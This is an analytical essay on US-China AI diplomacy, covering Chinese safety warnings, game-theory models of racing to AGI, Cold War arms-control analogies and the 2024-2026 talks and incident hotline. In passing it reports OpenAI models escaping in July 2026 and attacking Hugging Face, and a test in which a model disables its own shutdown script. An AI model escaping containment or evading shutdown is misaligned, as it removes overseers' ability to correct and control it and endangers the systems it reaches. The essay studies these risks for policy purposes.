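Older Western arguments reached Party writers too. Zhong retold the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses up the Earth to do it. Zhong also cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who told a conference in Shanghai in 2025 that the chance of completely losing control of AI was 10 to 20 percent.

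The *Qiushi* article therefore most plausibly resulted from several years of Chinese work, some of it with foreign scientists, and an American accident that made the danger look real. The September warnings and the approaching summit may have affected when the article appeared.

### How Washington hears China

In the September debate, American politicians talked a lot about China but much less about Chinese safety warnings. Like Johnson, Scott Bessent insisted that America had to stay ahead of China, but he also said AI companies should be accountable for what they made.

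In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) writes that he often hears Americans argue that the US can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't. Many of them first tell him that they aren't experts on China. The claim that China won't slow down is too confident. Chinese officials did reject the American calls for a slowdown, but the best-known proposal came with tighter chip controls. Nobody has shown how they would respond to a slowdown that bound both countries equally and came without such controls. A government unwilling to slow down can also still care about safety, as China's rules on AI agents show.

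Those who take the Chinese statements seriously include Sheehan and, to some extent, Thorbecke. Thorbecke thinks that Xi's interest in maintaining order offers a narrowing opportunity for cooperation, and that China is no longer a convincing excuse for lawmakers in Washington to do nothing. Chen's essay supports her view, because a Party that fears for its own survival has a selfish reason to keep AI under control. In November, Trump also seemed to take Xi's interest in safety at face value when he said after their meeting that the two had agreed to work on "joint guardrails".

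There are also reasons to suspect that China's safety warnings are tactical. Thorbecke thinks that Beijing clearly released the latest framework in English with Western audiences in mind. Zhong used the OpenAI accident to criticise American policy for paying too little attention to safety, and to oppose countries that put their own security above everyone else's. *Beijing Review*, an English-language state magazine, published a guest essay that likens the rivalry to a "technological security dilemma". *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Paraná, 2026) applies the idea to both countries, but its example of a company exploiting the race is OpenAI, so Beijing loses nothing by publishing such an essay.

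Chinese officials called talk like Amodei's fear-mongering, which made it harder for him to persuade Washington. This is a serious problem for the suspicion that China is trying to trick America into slowing down, because officials with that aim should have welcomed his campaign or at least kept quiet. Ma's suspicion of the American companies is similar, since each side imagines that the other wants it to slow down alone.

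A bid for global influence fits Chinese behaviour better. On 17 August the *People's Daily* gave its front page to two columns on AI, one about China and one about the world, laid out like a traditional couplet. The China Media Project reads them as a claim that the Party's approach to AI is legitimate at home and abroad. China has also been inviting other countries to join an AI organisation it leads, and Singapore was considering the offer in September, according to the *Straits Times*. A government recruiting members for such a body has a reason to sound responsible, particularly just after an American company has lost control of its models.

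The warnings may be sincere despite that motive, since Chinese officials can both fear losing control of AI and want credit for preventing it. But American officials who care mainly about influence will still see a rival trying to write the rules, even if they believe the warnings.

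## Whether a safety message can avoid feeding the race

People who warn governments about AGI usually say that it would be enormously powerful and that its builders could lose control of it. A government that believes both claims may still decide to race, because AGI's power is a reason to build it before a rival does. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who feared that officials facing a choice to "risk omnicide or lose" (omnicide means killing everyone) might accept a double-digit chance of losing control.

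Rendall and colleagues' own warning has the same problem. They oppose a race because the United States might lose it, because it might lead to nuclear war, and because people might lose control of AI altogether. A hawk could agree that losing to China would be terrible and conclude that America should try harder to win.

The danger of war also depends on how seriously officials take AGI. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This may lead them to neglect the danger of losing control of it, but it also makes them less likely to attack a rival's AI programme. A warning that convinced them would end the neglect but might also make an attack more likely.

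### When racing pays

A simple model shows how the two parts of a warning compete. Let V be the value a government places on being first to AGI, D the loss it expects if control fails, and c its estimate of the chance of keeping control. Suppose that nobody else will race if it doesn't, and count that outcome as zero. Racing is then worth cV − (1 − c)D, which is above zero when:

c > D / (V + D)

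If V and D are both 1, racing is worthwhile when the government thinks c, its chance of keeping control, is above 50 percent. Suppose a warning convinces it that AGI would bring military dominance, raising V to 4. The threshold falls to 20 percent, and the warning discourages racing only if it also convinces the government that c is below that. A government whose estimate of c fell from 40 to 25 percent would be more worried about losing control but also more willing to race.

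A warning can also raise D, for example by describing human extinction instead of an expensive accident. If D rises to 4 along with V, the threshold goes back to 0.5. But a government that is certain of keeping control will ignore D, however large it is.

Some evidence suggests that learning about AI raises V. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on a survey of 2,000 Americans. Those who said they were more familiar with AI thought American leadership in it was more important, but were no more or less worried about China leading. This is only a correlation, and people who like AI probably also use it more. Still, someone who explains to a senator how capable AI has become may be making the case for American leadership without mentioning China.

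### If the rival will race anyway

Danger deters a government much less if it expects its rival to race regardless, because staying out no longer avoids the danger. Suppose that winning is worth 1 to the government, the rival winning is worth −1, and either side losing control of the technology is worth −D. A country racing alone has a 50 percent chance of keeping control. If both race, each is equally likely to win, but the hurry cuts the chance of control to 40 percent. With the rival already racing, staying out is worth −0.5 − 0.5D and joining is worth −0.6D, so joining is better unless D is above 5. If the rival were not racing, a D of just over 1 would deter the government.

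If joining the race did not make control any less likely, no value of D would deter the government from joining. David Tan reaches the same conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), using a more elaborate model of a race already under way. Both sides suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it, so its harm cancels out when each side compares deploying AGI now with waiting. By this reasoning, even a serious accident short of extinction would not slow the race.

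The result depends on Tan's assumptions that second place is worth almost nothing and that a country cannot reduce the danger by waiting. An earlier RAND study, which Tan discusses, found that mutual restraint could be stable if the harm from losing control was greater than the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference to RAND having modelled governments that had not yet started racing. If that is right, how well warnings work depends heavily on the disputed question of whether China is racing. Convincing Washington that Beijing has not started could do more to restrain the US than another warning about catastrophe.

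In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a catastrophe must be before a country prefers to pause work on superintelligence. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing removes the risk if the country that paused still wins, but makes winning less likely. The table applies their formulas to a few cases. Each number is the smallest loss that would make a country pause, as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

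| Case | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal rivals, winner's advantage 30 percent smaller | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal rivals, outcome of the race less predictable | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Country slightly ahead, winner takes all | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Country slightly behind, winner takes all | 2.8 | 13.4 |

In the first case, if both countries put the loss at 5 times the prize, they are again in a Stag Hunt, where each will do what it expects the other to do, whether that is pausing or racing. Making the catastrophe sound worse wouldn't change either country's choice until they put the loss above 8.9 times the prize, whereas a credible sign that the rival would pause could change that choice immediately.

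The third row suggests that confident predictions encourage racing. If everyone knows how to build superintelligence, a small difference in speed is likely to decide who wins. Someone who gives a date for AGI in a warning may therefore do more harm than someone who admits how little anyone knows.

The same warning could also restrain the country in front but not the one behind. People may disagree about which country is in front. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that Americans were three times as likely to say China was ahead as to say America was, although many weren't sure. If politicians in both capitals think their own country is behind, both will be hard to deter.

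### Stressing the danger to the builder

The most direct way to discourage racing is to lower c by showing that whoever builds AGI may be unable to control it. A test in which a model disables its own shutdown script does this without implying that AGI would give anyone world domination.

There may be plenty of room to lower c in China. The Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* reports that students at top universities ranked misaligned AI as the least likely of several causes of human extinction, below nuclear war and pandemics. But students don't make policy, and by 2026 Chinese official documents expressed much more concern about loss of control than before.

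Many Americans already accept this part of the warning. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters in which 84 percent agreed that losing control of AI was a serious risk that Congress should address. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and people tend to agree with statements that sound sensible, so the true figure may be lower. But the poll also asked people to choose between policies, and 65 percent chose compulsory government review of the most capable models, while 22 percent chose voluntary review.

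But people who fear AI don't necessarily want to cooperate with other countries. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an experiment in several countries, found that people who saw AI as riskier were more supportive of rules that put safety before innovation. Respondents in Britain, Germany, India, Brazil and South Africa preferred international rules to national ones, while Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. A warning could persuade people in both China and the United States that AI is risky and still lead to two separate sets of rules, with each side unsure whether the other was following its own.

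### Leaving out the rival

A speaker who doesn't mention China gives American listeners one less reason to think about winning, but others can easily bring China up. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous uses of technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, responded by pointing to Alibaba's plans for superintelligence and saying that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

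The best experiment on race messages appears in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019). It could not test the effect of leaving China out of a message, because researchers first told every American participant that analysts believed the United States and China were starting an AI arms race. Some participants then read one of three short news articles. One quoted a national security official who wanted America to invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk on the danger that the race would lead to a catastrophic war. The third also mentioned this danger, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

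Only the Musk article had a clear effect. It reduced support for more American investment in military AI by 27 percent, and its readers were more likely to see military investment and cooperation with China as alternatives. Most other participants saw little conflict between the two. The nationalist article changed little, perhaps because all participants had already read about the race in the introduction.

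It is hard to say why the Musk article worked and the Hawking one didn't. The appeal to common humanity may have distracted readers from the danger, or people may have trusted the two men differently. With three articles and two questions, a single strong result could also be due to chance. The researchers tested messages about the danger of war, not of losing control, so their experiment provides little evidence about warnings of rogue AI.

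### Speaking to both countries

If Americans stress danger to Beijing and victory to Washington, they won't fool anyone for long, because each government reads what the other is told. Dario Amodei's combination of a slowdown with tighter chip controls had the same contradiction, even though he proposed both openly. Giving both audiences the same message avoids the contradiction, but people in each country may still react to it differently.

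In 2024, Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek published an experiment on the security dilemma in the United States and China, though it was not about AI. People in both countries, especially China, showed the kind of thinking that drives the dilemma. Asking people to take the other side's perspective changed the policies they preferred, often by making them favour escalation. Someone who imagines a frightened rival may expect that rival to strike, so telling Americans that their speeches frighten Beijing could backfire.

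Urgency may have a similar effect. In separate research, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer found that people who judge by intuition tend to favour standing firm and retaliating, while those who think carefully tend to favour diplomacy. If this applies to AI, a warning that leaves officials only a few months to act could make them more hawkish.

These experiments mostly involved ordinary people, but they may still be a fair guide to how officials would respond. Kertzer compared the effects of 162 experimental treatments on political elites and the public and concluded that political scientists had exaggerated the differences between them.

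### What persuaded the Soviet Union

The Pugwash Conferences have brought together scientists from rival countries since 1957. At meetings in the 1960s, American scientists argued that missile defence was counterproductive, because the other side would respond by building more missiles. According to slides by the physicist Frank von Hippel that Pugwash (2025) published, they convinced their Soviet colleagues, who convinced the Soviet leadership. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited such defences.

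The scientists had help from residents of American suburbs, who objected when the US Army wanted to put interceptors with nuclear warheads of up to five megatons near big cities. Congress began listening to scientific critics, and President Nixon eventually traded the American system for limits on the Soviet one. A case study, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, concludes that the meetings probably influenced Soviet policy, although it is hard to be certain.

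In the model's terms, the scientists lowered V by arguing that the Soviet Union had little reason to race for missile defence, because it wouldn't give its owner a lasting advantage. Soviet scientists used similar reasoning in the 1980s, when President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to intercept missiles partly from space. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* describes how Roald Sagdeev led studies recommending that the Soviet Union develop much cheaper countermeasures instead of copying the plan.

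*AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an article in the magazine Noema, presents the International Dialogues on AI Safety as a similar exchange. But the Pugwash argument would be harder to make about AGI. Physicists could calculate how many decoys would overwhelm a missile defence, whereas nobody can calculate what the first AGI would be worth. Scientists who think it would be worth a great deal can't honestly say otherwise, but they can say that the winner's lead might not last, because rivals could steal the technology or soon develop it themselves.

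### Nuclear winter

Warnings of nuclear winter resembled warnings about AGI more closely. In the early 1980s, scientists calculated that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cool the Earth enough to ruin harvests. A country that launched a large nuclear attack might therefore starve even if nobody fired back. This danger applied to both superpowers, and scientists in both countries studied it.

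American officials and experts used nuclear winter to support what they already believed. In *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, Rueter and Kalil describe hawks who cited it as a reason for new weapons and missile defence, and doves who cited it as a reason for arms control. In March 1985 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, sent Congress a report, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, whose policy section covered deterrence, the modernisation of American weapons and the Strategic Defense Initiative as well as arms reductions.

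The effect in Moscow is less clear. American intelligence analysts knew what Soviet leaders said publicly about nuclear winter but not what they privately thought, according to the CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*. In a documentary by Retro Report, von Hippel says that Mikhail Gorbachev later testified that nuclear winter had made him more concerned about the arms race. In 1987 Gorbachev and Reagan agreed to eliminate a class of nuclear missiles. Gorbachev had other strong reasons for this, including a weak economy, so nuclear winter was at most one cause among several.

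The comparison gives little reason to hope that a frightening enough forecast will end the race by itself. Forecasts of nuclear winter raised D for both countries, but American hawks replied that better weapons would make war less likely or less destructive. A hawk can similarly argue that the danger of AGI is why a careful country must build it first.

### Offering checks on both sides

A warning may work better if it comes with a way to verify that the other side has stopped. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers devices in AI chips that could enforce an agreement. In its model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each country and a catastrophe is worth 0. Suppose winning a race is worth 2, losing is worth 0, and a race has a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A country that could cheat undetected for a long time might have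 a 90 percent chance of winning if there was no catastrophe, so cheating would be worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 2, or 1.44. With quick detection, its chance of winning would be close to 50 percent and cheating would be worth about 0.8, less than keeping the agreement.

This approach doesn't require either government to become more frightened. But each side would have to trust the devices, and Beijing has already raised security concerns about Nvidia's ordinary chips. Beijing would want to inspect an American device thoroughly before letting it control Chinese computers.

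Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing research on keeping AI under control as an easier first step. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so a government can share such research for selfish reasons. Sharing it also shows that the government wants to cooperate.

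In the threshold model, safety research raises c, so a government that had held back because it expected to lose control might start racing once it thought it could keep control. Racing would be less dangerous, but countries might do more of it. That tradeoff seems worthwhile if they are going to race anyway, but much less so if they aren't.

### The case against keeping quiet

Even if every kind of warning can backfire, saying nothing would leave the subject to people who want a race. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then the head of the AI company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that America "Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Silence from safety researchers would not have stopped him. That same year, Wang and two co-authors also warned about "omnicide".

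Silence could also make Washington look more united than it is. In *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) surveyed nearly 500 American foreign policy professionals and found a wide range of views on China. Yet many perceived groupthink or "hawkflation", and about a quarter reported professional pressure. Someone under such pressure may find it easier to object to a race after a well-known scientist has done so.

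The public might support stricter rules on AI. In an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, most preferred such rules even if America might lose its lead over China as a result (Swartz 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). A year earlier, most voters in another survey by the same company had also wanted to keep the lead and slow China down. Voters thus want both stricter rules and the lead, and their answers depend on whether a pollster makes them choose.

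Roussel and colleagues argue that warnings have already influenced governments. In 2023 prominent researchers called for a pause and then compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Within months President Biden had signed his order on AI safety and 28 countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration. But ChatGPT had alarmed officials as well as researchers, so governments might have acted without the warnings. The calls for an American Manhattan Project came only a year after Biden's order, which was later revoked.

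### The case against restraint

Opponents of restraint worry that a warning will work in only one country. Americans can campaign, sue and vote against their government's AI policy, but a Chinese campaign against Beijing's policy would not get far. If warnings slow American laboratories and not Chinese ones, they help China. Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that China's lenient regulation may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

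This is a good objection to restraint by one country alone, and the table supports it, since a country that expects its rival to race needs a much stronger reason to pause. But it is a weaker objection to warnings that ask both countries to slow down on the same terms. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing has its own drawback, because it makes the other side more likely to race.

Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed that America race first and use part of its lead for safety later. Rendall and colleagues doubt this would work. China might attack before America finished, an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home, and the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether a superintelligence would share human goals. Aschenbrenner's plan also requires leaders to slow down just as they are winning, after years of promising to win. A message that made them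 more determined to win would make slowing down harder, even if it also made them fear losing control.

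## What official talks have changed

American and Chinese officials can ask each other directly about their AI plans instead of relying only on speeches and translations. They held their first formal talks on AI in 2024 and their second in 2026. Each government usually publishes its own account of a meeting, and the parts that appear in both accounts are the best guide to what the two sides agreed on.

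### Geneva and Lima

In November 2023 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco. The White House wrote that they had affirmed the need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems" through government talks. China's foreign ministry also listed AI talks among the results, but it gave more space to Xi's complaint that American export controls were holding back China's technology. The Commerce Department had tightened its chip export controls a month earlier.

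The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the head of the foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese side. American officials said beforehand that their technology controls were not up for negotiation. Afterwards the White House said it had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it had objected to American restrictions. Both sides called the discussion constructive. That August they agreed in principle to a second round, but Biden left office without holding one.

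Biden and Xi made one substantive statement, in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their accounts, along with a promise to develop military AI prudently. The United States had already committed to human control over nuclear decisions in 2022 and had been urging China to do the same. The statement is therefore the clearest case of the talks producing a new official Chinese position.

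The statement had no means of verification, and it covered only the final decision to fire. A system that detects an incoming attack and advises a president to fire back within minutes would comply with it, even if the president had no time to check the advice. The statement had little to do with AGI, since a government can keep people in charge of its missiles and still race to build superintelligence. But it showed that the two leaders could agree to a written limit on AI while their governments were in dispute over chips.

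### The talks resume under Trump

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), China's foreign ministry said a few days later that the two presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) had asked whether the summit could go beyond a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation, but the agreement to hold a dialogue was still procedural.

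By July the two sides were planning to meet in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage in the AI race, especially after China signed up 28 countries as AI partners in Shanghai. The deterrence model predicts that a rival will take an offer to talk as a sign of weakness, as these commentators did. But commentators don't make policy, and Beijing accepted the invitation.

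The meeting took place in New York on 20 September, as part of trade talks between Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one sentence on AI, at the end. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent then said the two sides had agreed on a formal channel with an emergency hotline. On 24 September, according to Beijing Daily, a *New York Times* reporter asked China's foreign ministry to confirm this. Two days later, both governments announced a channel.

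### A dialogue and a hotline

The September agreement provided for a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. Washington calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after its new name for AI, and Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical apart from the name, though the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council promised it "in November 2026". Both called it the *next* exchange, so they evidently counted the New York talks as the first.

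Neither government defined "incident". The American proposal in New York had set the threshold at threats to national security. The Chinese side seems to have had other cases in mind, judging by *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What Will China and the US Discuss in Their November AI Dialogue?"), published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. A person involved in the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November. The account suggested first agreeing on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control, and then settling which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a government that doesn't comply.

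Some events, such as a model escaping from a laboratory and attacking a power grid, would meet both definitions, but others would meet only one. If criminals used a Chinese open-weight model to attack American hospitals, Washington would probably see a threat to national security, while Beijing could say that the model had followed its users' instructions and that nobody had lost control of it.

The hotline would be most useful for preventing a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. If the OpenAI models that escaped in July 2026 had attacked a Chinese bank instead of Hugging Face, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion by America's best-known AI company and might well have suspected the American government. A quick warning from Washington could have offered them another explanation, but it would have worked only if OpenAI had told Washington promptly and the Chinese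 officials had believed the warning.

Governments also have reasons not to report an escaped model, since a report would reveal what the model can do and how badly its developer guarded it. A hotline is also of little use if the other side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that neither government had said who would staff the AI channel or what would follow an alert.

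### Kratsios's limit

Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science adviser, set a limit on the dialogue almost as soon as the governments announced it. In a post that Stan quotes, he wrote that the United States was committed to diplomacy on the subject, but that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. On 28 September the ministry called talks with the Americans an "important pathway" for spreading the benefits of AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian also wanted the discussion to include more countries' views. This is close to the drift that Kratsios had ruled out.

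The two governments can still warn each other about accidents despite the disagreement, because that requires no international body. The disagreement matters more for promises to slow down or to test models before release, since someone would have to check that both countries were keeping them. Kratsios's limit allows the two governments to inspect each other, but it makes it harder to give the job to a neutral inspector.

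### Three accounts of Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent said in New York that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, and said one aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, was less optimistic that day, saying there had been conversations "at a technical level" but there was nothing to announce (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026)).

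Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed to work on "joint guardrails", but he did not explain what these would be.

Bessent gave a more specific account on television the next day, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first described the commitment as always involving people in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then as not letting AI act alone in "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. The first, broader version would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

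The Chinese record is much shorter. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua attributes this to Xi alone, not to an agreement between the two leaders. The article mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. It reports that Trump called for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence", which sounds more like trade than safety.

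| Source | What it reports | Does it describe an agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Work on "joint guardrails" | Yes, but without details |
| Bessent | Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Yes, with varying scope |
| Xinhua | Xi's call for coordination on security risks and for human control of AI | No |

The Shenzhen commitment is weaker than the Lima one because both governments published the same commitment after Lima, whereas China has not publicly said that it made one at Shenzhen. An American official who later accused China of breaking it would have no Chinese text to cite. Xinhua's omission doesn't show that Bessent invented the agreement, since official summaries leave out a great deal and the two leaders may have reached an understanding that Beijing preferred not to publish.

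### Did the November round take place?

The second exchange under the September agreement was due by the end of November. On 8 October the foreign ministry declined to say when it would happen or whether senior officials would attend, and told a reporter to ask the department in charge (Wallstreetcn). On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the exchange as due that month, in a caption to an article by Abiri. By early December there seems to have been no public report that it had taken place.

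The two governments may have met without announcing it. They may also count something that has already happened as a round of talks, such as the technical conversations Rubio mentioned or the AI part of the Shenzhen summit. The White House's phrase "by November" is consistent with that. However, a round that settled the definition of an incident would have given both leaders something to announce, so it is fairly likely that the governments had not settled it by the time Trump and Xi met.

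### Talks in Richardson's equations

Talks could affect an attention spiral in two opposite ways. If officials learn that the other side is less determined to reach AGI than they feared, they should react less strongly to its next speech or model, which lowers *k* and *l* in Richardson's equations. But a summit on AI also makes both leaders spend more time on the subject and signals to every ministry that it matters, which raises *g* and *h*.

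When the two countries are alike, attention in each settles at *g* / (*a* − *k*). In the earlier example, with *a* = 0.5, *k* = 0.3 and *g* = 1, it settles at 5. Suppose talks raise *g* to 1.2. If they also lower *k* to 0.2, attention falls to 4. If they lower *k* only to 0.28, attention rises to about 5.5. The talks reduce attention only if they bring *k* below 0.26.

In the equations, a minister who worries about losing control of AI counts the same as one who wants to win the AI race, so more attention is not always bad. A dialogue that increased worry about losing control and reduced the desire to win would be a success even if total attention rose.

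### What there is evidence for

There is no public evidence yet that the talks have corrected anyone's false beliefs. Bessent was expressing a hope in his remark about misunderstandings. After Geneva, each side mostly reported what it had told the other, and Rubio's summary in November was similar: "we've heard their perspective, they've heard ours". Officials may have learned something in private, but American officials still talk about the race much as they did before.

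Talks can also correct only mistaken beliefs. If Chinese officials told the Americans that they had no crash programme for AGI, that would be what Jervis called a signal, and an American hawk could reasonably ask to see where the chips were going. Sharing test results for unreleased models would be more convincing, because it would reveal something governments normally prefer to hide.

There is better evidence that the talks show concern at the highest level. Xi has called for human control of AI at two summits with Trump, in September and in November, and he endorsed the Lima commitment in 2024. This makes it harder for Americans to claim that only Chinese professors worry about AI. Trump's position is less consistent. In September he agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting,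 he told foreign leaders that he opposed robust regulation.

AI has clearly risen on the diplomatic agenda. The delegations in Geneva were made up of officials little known outside their fields. In New York, a vice premier and a treasury secretary discussed AI, and a week later Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) listed it among the eight outcomes of a state visit. But the talks may be a result of this rise rather than its cause. American models that could attack infrastructure and Chinese models that rivalled American ones had already given both leaders good reasons to discuss AI. Nothing suggests that either government has spent more on AGI because of the talks.

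The best-documented pattern is that Washington often introduces new technology restrictions shortly before or after talks. It tightened its chip controls a month before the Woodside meeting, revoked some American companies' licences to supply Huawei a week before Geneva, and restricted high-bandwidth memory about two weeks after Lima. In November 2026 it issued the rule on renting chips abroad three days before Shenzhen. Washington restricts Chinese technology so often that some of the timing is coincidence, and not every meeting had a comparable new rule around it. Still, the talks have not stopped the restrictions. In one interview, Bessent both praised the military agreement and said that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

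Summits may have delayed some restrictions, such as those on sales to Megaspeed and the threatened sanctions on Moonshot. If diplomacy caused these delays, it slowed the part of the rivalry with the strongest evidence of escalation. But the delay in restricting chip rentals ended before the Shenzhen summit began.

The restrictions have not ended the talks either. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. In November 2026 it condemned the new chip rule, but Xi still met Trump that week and spoke about AI risks. Beijing evidently thought the relationship was worth keeping, though it probably cared more about trade and Taiwan than about AI.

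Abiri proposes that the dialogue next address what developers must do before releasing a system. This would suit Trump's condition that guardrails must not leave America far behind China, because a test required by both countries would slow both countries' companies. Compliance would also be easier to check than a promise about human control, since each government could ask to see the test results. But a company can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, including to build the next one, so a rule that applied only at release would not limit recursive self-improvement.
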